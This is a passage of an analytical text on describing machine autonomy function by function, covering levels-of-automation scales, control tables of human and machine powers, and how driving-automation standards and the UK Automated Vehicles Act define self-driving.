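This formula counts choices that give one function two levels and another none, such as a machine at both 3 and 7 in Observe with no level in Act. Only 4,096 of the 35,960 choices, about 11%, take exactly one cell from each column, so the formula should be *l*ᵈ. It is still unclear, as Williams was illustrating, what to do with a machine whose levels differ between functions.

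A machine with the profile (6, 6, 4, 7) is more automated than one with (5, 6, 2, 3) because it is at least as high in every function and higher in some. In general, a profile *x* is at least as automated throughout as a profile *y* if *xᵢ* ≥ *yᵢ* for every function *i*. Mathematicians call this a partial order because it leaves some pairs unranked. For example, (8, 8, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 8, 8) both average 5, but neither ranks above the other because each is higher in two functions.

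Taken literally, (8, 8, 2, 2) is an absurd design, because the computer would show nothing to the person who has to decide. Some of the 4,096 profiles are therefore useless in practice. But (6, 6, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 6, 6) are plausible designs that raise the same problem. The first might describe a storm-warning service in which software collects measurements and predicts the flood, and officials decide whether to close a bridge and then close it. The second might describe a benefits office in which clerks collect and interpret applicants' papers, and software grants or refuses each claim, makes any payment, and informs the clerks, who can still reverse the decision. It is hard to see what fact could settle which of the two is more automated.

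Most pairs of profiles are like this. For a single function, the chance that one randomly chosen level is at least as high as another is 36/64. For all four functions together it is (36/64)⁴, or about 0.10. Either profile could be the higher one, so the chance that two different profiles picked at random have an order is about twice that, or 0.20. Averaging the levels doesn't show when two profiles have no order. Exactly 315 profiles average 5, and no two of them have an order, because a profile that was higher on at least one function and no lower on the others would have a higher average.

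A single ladder of levels for whole machines must leave out most of these profiles. If each rung must be higher than the last in at least one function and lower in none, the sum of the four levels rises by at least one with each rung. The sum runs from 4 to 32, so the longest possible ladder has 29 rungs and leaves out the other 4,067 profiles.

Ranking the remaining pairs requires weights. Let *w*₁ to *w*₄ be the weights of the four functions, adding up to 1. Then (8, 8, 2, 2) scores 2 + 6(*w*₁ + *w*₂), and (2, 2, 8, 8) scores 2 + 6(*w*₃ + *w*₄). The first machine ranks as more autonomous exactly when observing and orienting together get more than half the weight. People can be right about both machines and still choose different weights. Someone worried about surveillance might well give observing and orienting more than half, and someone worried about wrongful refusals of benefits would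 give them less than half.

Weighted scores also assume that the distances between levels mean something. Williams argues that on the simpler single-column scales, level 6 is not twice as autonomous as level 3. Proud and colleagues tried to keep the steps in their four columns relatively consistent in size, but the numbers are still labels for verbal descriptions. Relabelling level 8 as level 12 would change neither the descriptions nor their order, but it would raise the average of (8, 8, 2, 1) from 4.75 to 6.75, moving it from below (5, 5, 5, 5) to above it. Comparing function by function gives the same result after any relabelling that keeps the levels in order.

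Sifakis's model gives only a partial order of autonomy, and only between agents pursuing identical goals, so it does not rank the storm service against the benefits office. Other engineers have accepted the need for weights. Williams and Scharre describe a framework from a working group at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that breaks a mission into sub-tasks and scores each for its complexity, the difficulty of its surroundings and the human's part in it. The framework then combines the weighted scores, level by level, into a single number for the whole mission. That number depends on the weights and on the list of sub-tasks.

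A task force of the US Defense Science Board wanted to abandon levels of autonomy altogether. It objected that they focused attention on the computer at the expense of its collaboration with people, and that a system could be at several levels at the same stage of a mission. It recommended stating explicitly which cognitive functions designers assign to the person and which to the computer, and allowing for changes between phases of the mission. In effect, this keeps the profile without the score, so the description depends entirely on the list of functions.

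### One task, two lists

Suppose the maker and the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner each list what it takes to keep a flat's floors clean.

| Maker's list | Who does it | Householder's list | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding when to clean | Householder | Deciding when to clean | Householder |
| Choosing a route | Robot | Clearing cables and socks off the floor | Householder |
| Noticing the stairs | Robot | Cleaning the floor | Robot |
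| Lifting the dirt | Robot | Cutting hair out of the brush | Householder |
| Recharging | Robot | Washing the filter | Householder |
| Emptying the bin | Householder | Emptying the bin | Householder |

The robot performs four of the six functions on the maker's list (67%) and one of the six on the householder's (17%). Both lists are accurate, but the maker left out some chores and the householder grouped all the robot's work into one entry. Combining the lists gives nine functions, of which the robot performs four (44%). That figure isn't final either, because an engineer could split "choosing a route" into mapping the rooms, locating the robot on the map and planning a path.

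Splitting a function has the same effect as giving it more weight. Dividing Observe into watching and listening, each at the level Observe had, changes the earlier profiles (8, 8, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 8, 8) to (8, 8, 8, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 2, 8, 8). Their averages were equal but are now 5.6 and 4.4. Dividing Act in two instead would put the second machine ahead by the same margin. Someone who averages the functions on a list and claims to use no weights is therefore using weights set by how the list's author divided the task.

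In the NASA results, the list for the period before launch includes four functions for the pad abort and seven for flight rules, one for each subject: vehicle systems, consumables, ground systems, space systems, guidance, control and navigation. All seven flight-rule functions scored 4.00, and the average of these eleven functions is about 4.56. If the team had listed "flight rules" as one function with the same score, the average of the resulting five functions would have been about 5.24 for the same software. Proud and colleagues did not publish such an average, and its dependence on how the functions are divided is a good reason not to.

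Comparing two machines function by function is less sensitive to how the task is divided. Suppose robot A is at level 5 in navigation and robot B is at level 4. If navigation is then split into mapping and path planning, A might be at levels 7 and 3, and B at 4 and 4. The original levels were right if a function's level is the average of its parts, but A is now behind in path planning. A finding that one machine is more automated than another in every function is therefore always provisional, because a finer division may reveal a part in which the other machine is ahead. Under the averaging rule, however, a finer division cannot reverse the order, because if B were at least as high as A in both parts, its average could not be lower.

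The division has no natural stopping point inside the machine either. Baker and colleagues propose building autonomy into every level of a spacecraft, from whole systems down through subsystems and assemblies to components, partly on the model of animal reflexes that work without the brain. In one of their examples, the drive that turns a solar panel has a sensor that measures the current, a controller that detects when it drops, and a motor that turns the panel back towards the sun. Charging the batteries looks like a single action from the ground, but it involves another round of sensing, analysis, selection and action. Combining the four stages with the four purposes in Baker and Phillips already gives 16 functions. With eight levels for each function, there are 8¹⁶ possible profiles, or about 281 trillion. One machine could still be described with only 16 entries, but there are too many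 possible machines to arrange in a useful order.

### Whether purpose, law or risk can settle the division

Some ways of dividing a task don't suit the purpose of the description. NASA's designers needed functions they could build and cost, so a list with only "survival" and "success" would have been little use to them. Baker and Phillips wrote partly for lawmakers and the general public, who would have no use for a table of 137 rows.

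The purpose of a list of functions also suggests how finely to divide the task. A function needs splitting if its parts would get different answers to the question being asked, and otherwise it can stay whole. The help-desk technicians correct the robot's map but leave its path planning alone, so mapping and path planning must be separate functions if the question is whose intervention the robot needs. Lifting the dirt can remain one function, even though it involves both a brush and a fan, because the answer is the same for both. People ask different questions about the same machine, so this rule doesn't produce one correct list, but it does show when a list is too coarse. A list meant to show who controls what is too coarse if it merges two functions that different people control.

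The law can stipulate which functions to distinguish. Boulanin (2016), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sorts the functions of weapons into five areas: mobility, health management, interoperability, battlefield intelligence and the use of force. He reports a growing consensus among delegates and experts at the United Nations talks that the last two, sometimes called critical functions, are the real concern. Autonomous navigation and refuelling trouble international lawyers much less, though Boulanin does not dismiss them.

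This gives a reason to examine some functions more closely than others, but a legal category can be too coarse. "Use of force" in this scheme includes searching for targets, detecting, identifying, tracking and prioritising them, and attacking. Suppose software did everything except attack, and an officer pressed a button to attack whatever was at the top of its list. A government could truthfully report that a human carries out the attack. Whether the officer also chose the target would depend on how much of the software's work anyone could check before the button was pressed. A statute can oblige everyone to use the same division, which is useful when they argue in the same court, but it can't ensure that the division makes the distinctions that matter.

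Risk looks like a better guide, since it seems sensible to divide a task most finely where a failure would do the most harm. An assessor can begin with a coarse list of functions, find the dangerous ones and split those, which is probably the best available method. It will still miss a function that nobody thought to include, because risk assessments usually start from a list. NASA's questionnaire, for example, includes a question about how critical a function is to crew safety, which nobody can answer for a function that isn't on the list. The robot that drove over fresh varnish in the hall chose an efficient route, detected the stairs and returned to its dock, but nobody checked whether the floor was wet. A human cleaner would have done that without being asked, so neither the maker nor the householder had ever thought of it as part of the job.

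Automation can also add functions to a task. Parasuraman and colleagues emphasise that it changes human activity rather than merely replacing it. Before the robot arrived, nobody had to pick up every cable before nine o'clock, rescue a machine from under the sofa or check whether a "cleaning complete" message was true. A list copied from the work people did before would omit these jobs, so whoever writes the list needs to revisit it after watching the machine and the people around it for a while.

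## Who can do what: the control relations for a single function

The control relation for a function consists of the separate powers over it and who holds each one. Saying only who performs the function leaves out most of these powers. A robot vacuum cleaner picks its own route, for example, but the householder can still close a door, check the robot's map, switch it off or use an ordinary vacuum cleaner instead. Engineers have distinguished many such powers since the 1970s, usually by building them into a numbered scale of levels.

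### Sheridan's ten levels as a list of powers

The best-known scale of automation comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed how people control undersea vehicles from a distance, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank proposed levels of automation to counter the popular idea that a system was either automated or not. Critics later objected that the levels gave designers no guidance, but Sheridan and Verplank had never intended them to.

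Williams and Scharre print a later, condensed wording of the ten levels. Suppose an underwater arm has to pick up a broken cable, which it could grip in several places. The table restates each level as a set of powers over the choice of where to grip. A dash means that the power does not arise or that the wording does not specify it.

| Level | Who proposes a grip | Who chooses | Who must approve | Who may veto | Who must hear about it afterwards |
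|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human | Human | – | – | – |
| 2 | Computer, listing every option | Human | – | – | – |
| 3 | Computer, listing a few | Human | – | – | – |
| 4 | Computer, suggesting one | Human | – | – | – |
| 5 | Computer | Computer | Human | – | – |
| 6 | Computer | Computer | Nobody | Human, for a limited time | – |
| 7 | Computer | Computer | Nobody | Nobody | Human, always |
| 8 | Computer | Computer | Nobody | Nobody | Human, on request |
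| 9 | Computer | Computer | Nobody | Nobody | Human, if the computer so decides |
| 10 | Computer | Computer | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

At levels 2 to 4 the operator makes the choice, but from fewer options at each level. An operator who sees three possible grips can't pick a fourth that the computer discarded, so the computer has already made part of the choice. At level 5 the operator can still refuse the computer's suggestion, as at level 4, but the computer now moves the arm.

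If the operator does nothing, the arm stays still at level 5 but grips the cable at level 6. Level 6 allows a "restricted time" for a veto but doesn't specify how long. Suppose the computer allows ten seconds, a signal takes one second each way, and the operator needs seven seconds to study the picture. That leaves one second to spare. If a designer cuts the limit to five seconds, the system is still at level 6, but the operator can no longer make an informed veto in time. A description of a veto should therefore include its time limit. Experiments are needed to show how well people use vetoes, even with plenty of time.

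Levels 7 to 10 differ mainly in what the human finds out. Nobody can correct an action they never hear about, but the wording doesn't specify whether a person who does hear about it can do anything. An operator at level 7 might be able to make the arm let go of the cable, or might only be able to read that the arm has gripped it. The NASA scale by Proud and colleagues is clearer, since level 6 of its Act column allows an override afterwards.

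The condensed wording also has no level for a very common arrangement, in which a human chooses without help and a computer then does the work. For example, a passenger in a lift chooses the floor, and the lift goes there. All ten levels also take the goal as given; someone has already decided that the arm should recover the cable.

### Switching on, setting the scope and taking the initiative

The US Navy's Office of Naval Research used a six-level scale that includes some of the missing powers. At the first level, "human operated", everything the system does results directly from human action, although it may display information from its sensors. A "human assisted" system acts only alongside human input, as anti-skid brakes do. A "human delegated" system, such as an automatic flight control, does a limited job by itself once a person switches it on, and only one of them does the job at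 a time. This level adds the power to hand a function over and take it back.

At the fourth level, "human supervised", the system does many things within top-level permissions, and its supervisor can understand its behaviour and redirect it. It may not start any activity outside its current tasks. At the fifth level, "mixed initiative", the human and the system can each start actions in response to what they sense, and there are means of regulating the system's authority in relation to its operators. A "fully autonomous" system performs all the activities it was designed for without human intervention, under all the conditions its designers planned for.

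Like the four-place relation, that last definition doesn't specify whether people can interfere. Whether a machine meets it also depends on how much its designers planned for, so a fire sprinkler arguably reaches the top level, while a sophisticated aircraft that needs a person for one of its twenty activities doesn't.

The fourth level combines broad permissions, behaviour that people can understand and the power to redirect. A system with broad permissions that nobody can understand doesn't fit there, and it may not fit anywhere else on the scale. How the brakes are classified depends on which function is considered. Braking as a whole is "human assisted", because it starts only when the driver presses the pedal. But the system then releases and reapplies the pressure many times a second without the driver's approval, which would put that smaller function near the top of Sheridan's scale.

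### In, on and out of the loop

A person "in the loop" can approve the machine's action, one "on the loop" can watch and step in, and one "out of the loop" can do neither. Sheridan's level 5 clearly puts the human in the loop. Level 6 is harder to place, because the machine pauses as if for approval but goes ahead if it gets no answer. At level 7, the person who receives the machine's report could be on the loop or out of it, depending on whether they can interrupt anything.

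Whether a human is in the loop depends on the function, though people talk about "the" loop as if a machine had only one. The operator of a camera drone, for example, may be in the loop for taking photographs, on the loop for the route, and out of the loop for the small corrections that keep the drone level in a gust.

A human's position depends on more than the design. The National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) distinguishes scripted vehicles, such as guided weapons that follow a preplanned script with no human interaction after launch, from supervised vehicles, whose operators make decisions over a communications link. If that link fails, the operator is no longer in the loop, even though nobody has changed the vehicle or its orders.

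### What a second axis adds

Simmler and Frischknecht (2020), in *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration*, wanted a scheme that people with little or no technical expertise could use. Their first axis, automation, has five levels: the machine offers options, acts if a human approves, acts unless a human vetoes, acts and then informs a human, or acts without informing anyone. These correspond roughly to Sheridan's levels 2 to 4, 5, 6, 7 and 10. The axis leaves out purely manual work because that involves no collaboration.

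Their second axis, technical autonomy, depends on four yes-or-no questions: whether a user or observer can trace how the machine gets from input to output, whether the same input always leads to the same output, whether the machine can learn from experience, and whether it can take in data beyond its original input, for instance from other systems. A simple calculator is at level 1 because it is traceable and predictable, doesn't learn and can't take in additional data. A program that always gives the same answer to the same input is at level 2 if users can't trace how it weighs different factors. Level 3 adds output that varies for the same input, level 4 adds learning, and level 5 adds openness to new data, as when a learning system draws on the internet.

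Simmler and Frischknecht illustrate the difference with two self-driving cars. Neither needs human intervention, so both are at the top of the automation axis. One follows fixed rules and always responds to the same information in the same way, while the other learns from its driving and exchanges data with other machines. The division of tasks between human and machine is the same for both cars, but it is much harder for a person who sets limits to work out in advance what the second car will do within them. The second axis is also informative at lower levels of automation. A doctor who must approve every diagnosis has the same formal power over traceable and untraceable programs, but can check the reasoning only of a traceable one.

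The separation also fixes a problem with some single scales of autonomy. In 2004, a NATO industry study group used four levels: remote control, fixed programming, goal-directed behaviour under fixed rules, and learning. On that scale, a learning system always ranks as more autonomous than one that doesn't learn, even if a person has to approve everything the learning system does.

The second axis also has gaps. Its four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible sets of answers. Simmler and Frischknecht hold that a system that learns can't be fully determined, which rules out four sets, but only five of the remaining twelve have a level. For example, a thermostat that sets itself to the average of its owner's last ten choices learns, and anyone can check its calculation by hand, but the scale has no level for a machine that is both traceable and able to learn. Simmler and Frischknecht acknowledge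 that they simplified the answers to yes or no to keep the scheme practical.

Simmler and Frischknecht's use of "autonomy" is also far from the functional one. They observe that people tend to call something autonomous when it appears untraceable, and their levels of autonomy partly follow that habit. A slot machine's workings are hidden and its output varies by chance, so it reaches level 3, above an autopilot that always responds to the same readings in the same way. The autopilot may well be flying without anyone's intervention, which is autonomy in the functional sense, but Simmler and Frischknecht would record that on their automation axis.

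Shneiderman (2020) proposes a different pair of axes, the level of automation and the level of human control, and recommends aiming high on both. This is possible when the powers are considered separately. For example, an autopilot can do all the flying while the pilot keeps the power to set the course, watch the instruments and take over. Sheridan's single scale has no place for this combination, because more automation on that scale always means less human control.

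### The case against single ladders

In the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the US task force explained why it wanted to abandon levels of autonomy. It had reviewed many studies of these levels funded by the Department of Defense and found them unhelpful to designers. It argued that engineers had misread Sheridan, whose levels described how human and machine were interacting at a given moment in a mission. It said planners had turned the levels into a roadmap that gave each vehicle a single level and defined progress as reaching the next one.

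The task force objected that a system can be at several levels at once and that the division of work changes between phases. A drone illustrates both objections. It might follow its waypoints by itself while a person studies every picture. Software might also plan the route before take-off, replan it when the weather worsens, and sort the data on the way home. People may do more or less in each phase, depending on how complicated the surroundings are and how quickly someone has to respond.

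The task force's framework also divides "the human" into several roles. A vehicle or sensor operator controls movement, sensors and communications. A team leader plans the mission and coordinates several vehicles, and a mission commander assesses the wider situation and deals with contingencies. Automating route planning might reduce the team leader's work but leave the operator's job much the same, a difference that can't be shown on a scale with only "human" and "computer" on it.

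These are good arguments against giving a whole vehicle one level, but not against using Sheridan's distinctions for one function at a given moment, which is close to what the task force says they were originally for. The task force's evidence that levels lead to bad designs is weaker. It reports that it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol, but it attributes this to demand that had outgrown the system's designed capacity, and it doesn't compare programmes that used levels with programmes that didn't.

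Single scales of autonomy are still in use. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's guide *Autonomy* has six levels, from "manual" to "machine only", based partly on the car industry's levels of driving automation. Its manual level includes running a script whose outcome the human operator fully knows and controls, whereas the National Research Council counted vehicles that follow a preplanned script as one of three types of autonomous system.

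### A table of seven powers

A control table gives each function a row and each power a column, which avoids the ladder. The table below combines distinctions that appear separately in these sources, none of which contains the table itself.

| Power | What its holder can do | Where the distinction comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Set goals and limits | Fix what the function is for and what it must not do | Naval Research level 4; Defense Science Board |
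| Choose | Select one action from those available | Sheridan and Verplank, levels 2 to 5 |
| Approve | Permit or refuse an action before it starts, or veto it within a stated time | Sheridan and Verplank, levels 5 and 6 |
| Perform | Carry the action out | Naval Research levels 1 to 3 |
| Monitor | Find out what is happening while it happens | Human on the loop; Naval Research level 4 |
| Stop | Interrupt the action once it has started | Human on the loop |
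| Reassign | Move a power over the function to another party | Naval Research levels 3 and 5; Defense Science Board |

Every cell should contain an entry, even if it is "nobody", because a blank could mean either that nobody holds the power or that nobody has checked. Two names in a cell mean that either party can use the power alone. If both have to agree, the cell should say so, because a system that either of two officers can stop is very different from one that they can only stop together.

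Reassigning differs from the other six powers because it changes who holds them. An operator who cannot steer but can reassign the steering can gain control of it in one step. The reassigning column may therefore be a good place to start when working out who is in charge of a function.

Simmler and Frischknecht's second axis belongs in a note beside the row rather than in an eighth column, because it describes the machine and not anyone's power over it. But some of their questions help identify parties the table should name. If a machine learns, someone may be able to choose what it learns from, and that person shares the power to set goals and limits.

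### A reconnaissance aircraft before and after losing its radio link

In an invented example, an unarmed aircraft watches a road through the hills. Before take-off, its commander sets the area, the permitted heights, the fuel reserve and what the aircraft will do if it loses contact. An operator on the ground controls it by radio. The software keeps the aircraft steady, proposes routes, and flies a route once the operator approves it. The operator points the camera with a joystick while the commander watches the video. The software marks vehicles in the images, and the operator confirms each mark before it goes into the report. The commander chooses when to end the mission, and the software then flies the aircraft home and lands it. Air traffic controllers can follow the aircraft on radar.

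In normal flight the control table looks like this.

| Function | Set goals and limits | Choose | Approve | Perform | Monitor | Stop | Reassign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping steady | Manufacturer | Software | Nobody | Software | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Flying a route | Commander | Software | Operator | Software | Operator, air traffic control | Operator | Operator, software |
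| Pointing the camera | Commander | Operator | Nobody | Operator | Commander | Operator | Operator, software |
| Marking vehicles | Commander | Software | Operator | Software | Operator | Operator | Commander |
| Ending the mission | Commander | Commander | Nobody | Software | Operator, air traffic control | Commander | Commander, software |

A manufacturer would probably advertise this aircraft as "semi-autonomous". The label is fair, but it would also fit an aircraft whose software pointed the camera while the operator flew by hand. The aircraft has no single level on Sheridan's scale either. Pointing the camera is at level 1, flying a route and marking vehicles are at level 5, and keeping steady is at about level 7. Ending the mission has no level in the condensed wording, because the commander alone makes the decision and the software carries it out.

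Now the radio link fails. After 30 seconds without a signal, the software ends the mission and plans a route home within the commander's limits. It points the camera straight down and keeps recording.

| Function | Set goals and limits | Choose | Approve | Perform | Monitor | Stop | Reassign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping steady | Manufacturer | Software | Nobody | Software | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
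| Flying a route | Commander | Software | Nobody | Software | Air traffic control | Nobody | Software |
| Pointing the camera | Commander | Software | Nobody | Software | Nobody | Nobody | Software |
| Marking vehicles | Commander | Software | Operator, after landing | Software | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Ending the mission | Commander | Software | Nobody | Software | Air traffic control | Nobody | Software |

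A different party holds the power in 19 of the 35 cells, but only one of those is in the "Perform" column. Counting the functions that the software performs would therefore show only a rise from four to five. Every entry under "Stop" has changed from a person to nobody, so if the flight home passes over a town, the camera films it and nobody can switch the camera off. The air traffic controllers can watch the aircraft and clear other traffic out of its way, but they can't turn it round.

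Losing the link affects the two functions that needed the operator's approval differently. The software can store its marks on the images until the operator confirms them after landing. But an aircraft in flight can't wait indefinitely for someone to approve a route. If the commander wanted a human to approve every route, the aircraft would have to circle until the link came back or the fuel ran low. Designers who promise human approval for a function should therefore also state what happens when no human can answer.

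This kind of automatic return is ordinary technology. The Defense Science Board listed return to base after lost communications among the proven capabilities that the US military was not using enough. Williams and Scharre reproduce a scale for uncrewed aircraft, numbered from 0 to 10, on which preprogrammed plans for aborting a mission appear at level 1, just above remote piloting. An aircraft could therefore be near the bottom of that scale during a flight that nobody on the ground can interrupt. An aircraft without such a plan would be at a lower level and might well be more dangerous, since it would have no preset response to losing communications.

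The "Reassign" column shows how the change came about. The software could already take over three of the five functions while the link was working and the operator seemed to be in charge. It needed nobody's permission at the time, because the rule about 30 seconds of silence had given it permission before take-off. Detecting a lost link is therefore a function in its own right and should have its own row. If the aircraft's receiver broke, the software would take control of the camera even if the ground equipment was working and the operator had done nothing wrong.

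In the table, the software returns the functions to the operator as soon as it detects a signal, when the operator may be on the phone trying to find out where the aircraft is. Nobody might be pointing the camera for a few seconds, which is harmless, but the same rule could be dangerous for a function such as steering. A designer could fix this by changing the entry from "Software" to "Software and operator, both", so that the handover waits until the operator accepts it.

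Both tables omit anyone who jams the aircraft's radio link. The Defense Science Board warned that uncrewed vehicles were vulnerable to radio jamming, and anyone who can jam this aircraft's link for 30 seconds can end its mission and send it home. While the jamming lasts, the jammer has more control over where the aircraft goes than its operator does, even though nobody gave the jammer that power and a table copied from the operating manual would leave it out.

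## Function-based definitions in law and technical standards

A control table describes one machine, but laws and technical standards have to cover thousands, including some not yet built, and laws also have to make someone answerable for them. Since 2012, rule-makers for weapons, cars and ships have defined autonomy by what a machine does without human intervention. They disagree about whether only watching the machine counts as intervention, so the same arrangement can be autonomous under one set of rules and not under another.

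### The six levels of driving automation

Carmakers and regulators commonly classify automated driving by levels that SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued in 2014. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) divides driving into three parts. The strategic part is deciding whether, when and where to go, and by what route. The tactical part is manoeuvring in traffic, such as choosing a speed or overtaking. The operational part is the split-second work of steering, accelerating and braking.

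The levels leave out the strategic part of driving and cover the other two, which SAE together calls the dynamic driving task. SAE divides this task into six subtasks: steering, controlling speed, monitoring the surroundings, responding to what turns up, planning manoeuvres, and making the car noticeable with lights, horn and signals. It treats "fallback" as a separate function. When a part fails or the car is about to leave the conditions the feature was designed for, such as slow, dense motorway traffic, someone or something has to take over the driving or bring the car to a safe stop.

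| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | – |
| 1 | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | User, who must be ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

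In terms of the relation *A*(*m*, *p*, *f*, *c*), each step up to level 4 gives the system another function or part of one, while the step from 4 to 5 only widens the conditions. SAE warns that the numbers don't rank the levels by merit or sophistication, and it forbids fractions such as 2.5. Still, the system never does less at a higher level, so the levels form a single sequence that leaves out some combinations of functions. The steering and speed column has three possible entries and the next two columns have two each, which makes 12 combinations, but only five appear in the table. The table omits, for example, a car that a person drives by hand but that pulls over by itself if the driver faints. SAE would probably put this car at level 0, the same level as a car that would keep going.

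SAE avoids the mistake the Defense Science Board criticized by assigning levels to features instead of vehicles. One car may offer level 1 cruise control, a level 2 motorway assistant, a level 3 feature for traffic jams and level 4 parking. Its level at any moment is that of the feature in use.

The levels also affect who can take back the driving. Up to level 3, the system must disengage as soon as the user requests it. At levels 4 and 5 it may delay disengaging, for example until the vehicle has left a fast convoy whose gaps are too small for human drivers. Some vehicles may have no working steering wheel or pedals, only an emergency lever that stops them.

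Under SAE's definitions, human intervention affects a feature's level only if a person takes over the driving or the fallback. A feature that occasionally relies on a remote person for the fallback is therefore at level 3, not level 4. But remote assistants may help a level 4 taxi in difficulty without lowering its level, even if it needs help several times a day, so the level is a poor guide to how much a fleet depends on people.

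According to SAE, no set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level, and manufacturers assign the level according to what they designed the feature to do. A level 3 user who falls asleep is still the "fallback-ready user", and a prototype designed for level 4 stays at level 4 even while a test driver has to supervise it and sometimes grab the wheel. An SAE level therefore records only what the manufacturer intends the machine to do, while the functional definition requires that the machine can do the job without help.

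That is a weak basis for assigning blame, and SAE describes its levels as technical, not legal, but governments attach legal consequences to them. According to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*, two mandatory Chinese standards due to take effect in 2027 will make carmakers bear some legal responsibility at levels 3 and 4. Until now, carmakers have often argued after a crash that the feature was only an assistant and the driver should have paid attention. Some also advertised "L2.9" driving, although SAE forbids fractional levels. If responsibility depends on the level, a carmaker has a reason to assign a low one and advertise something that sounds higher. In October 2025, a car in assisted mode ran into a broken-down lorry on an expressway in Jiangxi, killing a family of three. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds,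 and investigators named over-reliance and distraction as the primary causes.

### Why SAE avoids the word "autonomous"

In 2021, SAE listed "autonomous" among the terms it would not use. SAE noted that researchers in robotics and AI had used the word for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently, but that people had gradually stretched it to mean "automated". Some applied it only to level 5, others to every level, and some US states wrote it into law for roughly level 3 and above. SAE also objected that autonomy means self-governance in law, while even the most advanced driving systems follow algorithms and their users' commands.

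SAE's other, less familiar objection is that "autonomous" hides whether a car depends on outside parties for important functions, such as collecting data. SAE would call a car that depends on them "cooperative". The four-place relation handles this case without a new word, since the car can be autonomous from its passenger but not from the company that sends it data. SAE instead dropped "autonomous" altogether, which is safer if most readers will ignore the relation's other three places.

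SAE also discourages the term "control" because lawyers and engineers mean different things by it. Someone who hears that the driver "does not have control" may wrongly conclude that no human has any authority over the car.

SAE International published the current edition of its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* in September 2026. This edition keeps levels 0 to 5 but gives them plainer descriptions. It now describes Level 3, for example, as automated driving under defined conditions, with a human needed after an alert or an evident malfunction. SAE cautions that these descriptions are not the definitions, and that the document is not a safety standard.

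### The UK Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines "autonomously", "self-driving" and "control", all terms that SAE discourages. A vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if it is designed or adapted so that a feature will let it travel autonomously, and if that feature enables it to do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously if its equipment, not an individual, is controlling it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". "Control" means control of the vehicle's motion.

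The monitoring condition excludes ordinary level 2 systems, which may steer and brake for an hour without help but require the driver to watch the road the whole time. It also makes "autonomously" depend on what people are doing, whereas the four-place relation depends on what the machine can do. Read literally, the condition means that a car stops travelling autonomously when its owner watches the road, ready to intervene, and starts again when the owner stops watching. The car would keep its authorisation, because the self-driving test concerns its design and capabilities.

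"An individual" need not be in the vehicle. A delivery company's vans don't travel autonomously if staff watch each van's cameras, ready to brake at any moment, but they probably do if staff only respond to requests for advice from the vans. Cases in between depend on what counts as "immediate", which the definition doesn't specify in seconds.

The Secretary of State, the minister responsible, decides whether a vehicle passes the test, so its maker's stated intention is not enough. The assessment covers particular locations and circumstances, so a car may pass on motorways but fail in towns. The minister must also publish safety principles that aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

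Each authorisation must identify the feature, how to switch it on and off, and whether it requires a "user-in-charge". *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, a summary by the law firm SHMA, defines this as a person in the vehicle who isn't driving while the feature is engaged but is in a position to take over. Osborne (2025), in *The UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, considers the most important point to be that drivers will not be liable for how the vehicle behaves in self-driving mode.

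The Act assigns some of a driver's duties to companies, dividing them by function. Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which has general responsibility for keeping the vehicle able to pass the test. On journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator would have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. For example, if a driverless taxi starts misreading a new kind of road sign, the problem seems to fall to the self-driving entity, whereas the operator is responsible for responding if a passenger falls ill.

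The Act also covers the handover from car to person, which it calls a transition demand. Where the rules require a car to be able to issue transition demands, the minister must aim to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that any lawful user, including users with disabilities, can perceive them. The user must have enough time to prepare and take over, and the car must keep driving safely in the meantime and deal safely with a user who never responds.

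That last duty goes beyond SAE's level 3. SAE expects a level 3 system to keep driving for at least several seconds after asking for help, but relies on the user for what follows. A carmaker may add a mechanism that stops the car if nobody responds, but SAE treats it as outside the levels. Two level 3 cars could therefore differ in whether they stop when the user is asleep, and only one of them might be fit for authorisation in Britain. A level 3 user also has to notice obvious failures that the car doesn't announce, such as a broken suspension, whereas a transition demand always begins with a message from the car.

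The minister may suspend an authorisation if an authorised car commits a traffic infraction, a power that would not appear in an operator's control table. The authorisation can cover every vehicle of that type, and the suspension can take effect as soon as the self-driving entity receives notice, possibly before thousands of owners know about it. The minister must therefore also impose requirements that make people less likely to use a car's feature without knowing that its authorisation has changed.

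The Act became law in May 2024, but in June 2026 the official text still marked the part containing these rules as prospective, meaning not yet in force. A carmaker can also avoid the responsibilities by not applying for authorisation, in which case the human remains the driver. The Act's separate restrictions on marketing should make it harder to sell that car as self-driving.

### Ships with some autonomous functions

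The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, earlier graded whole ships on a scale of four degrees of autonomy. The IHO (2023), the international organisation for nautical charts, quotes the upper three. At degrees two and three, people operate the ship from another place, and the degrees differ only in whether seafarers are on board. At degree four, the ship's operating system makes the decisions. The scale therefore separates degrees two and three by where people are, but defines degree four by who makes the decisions.

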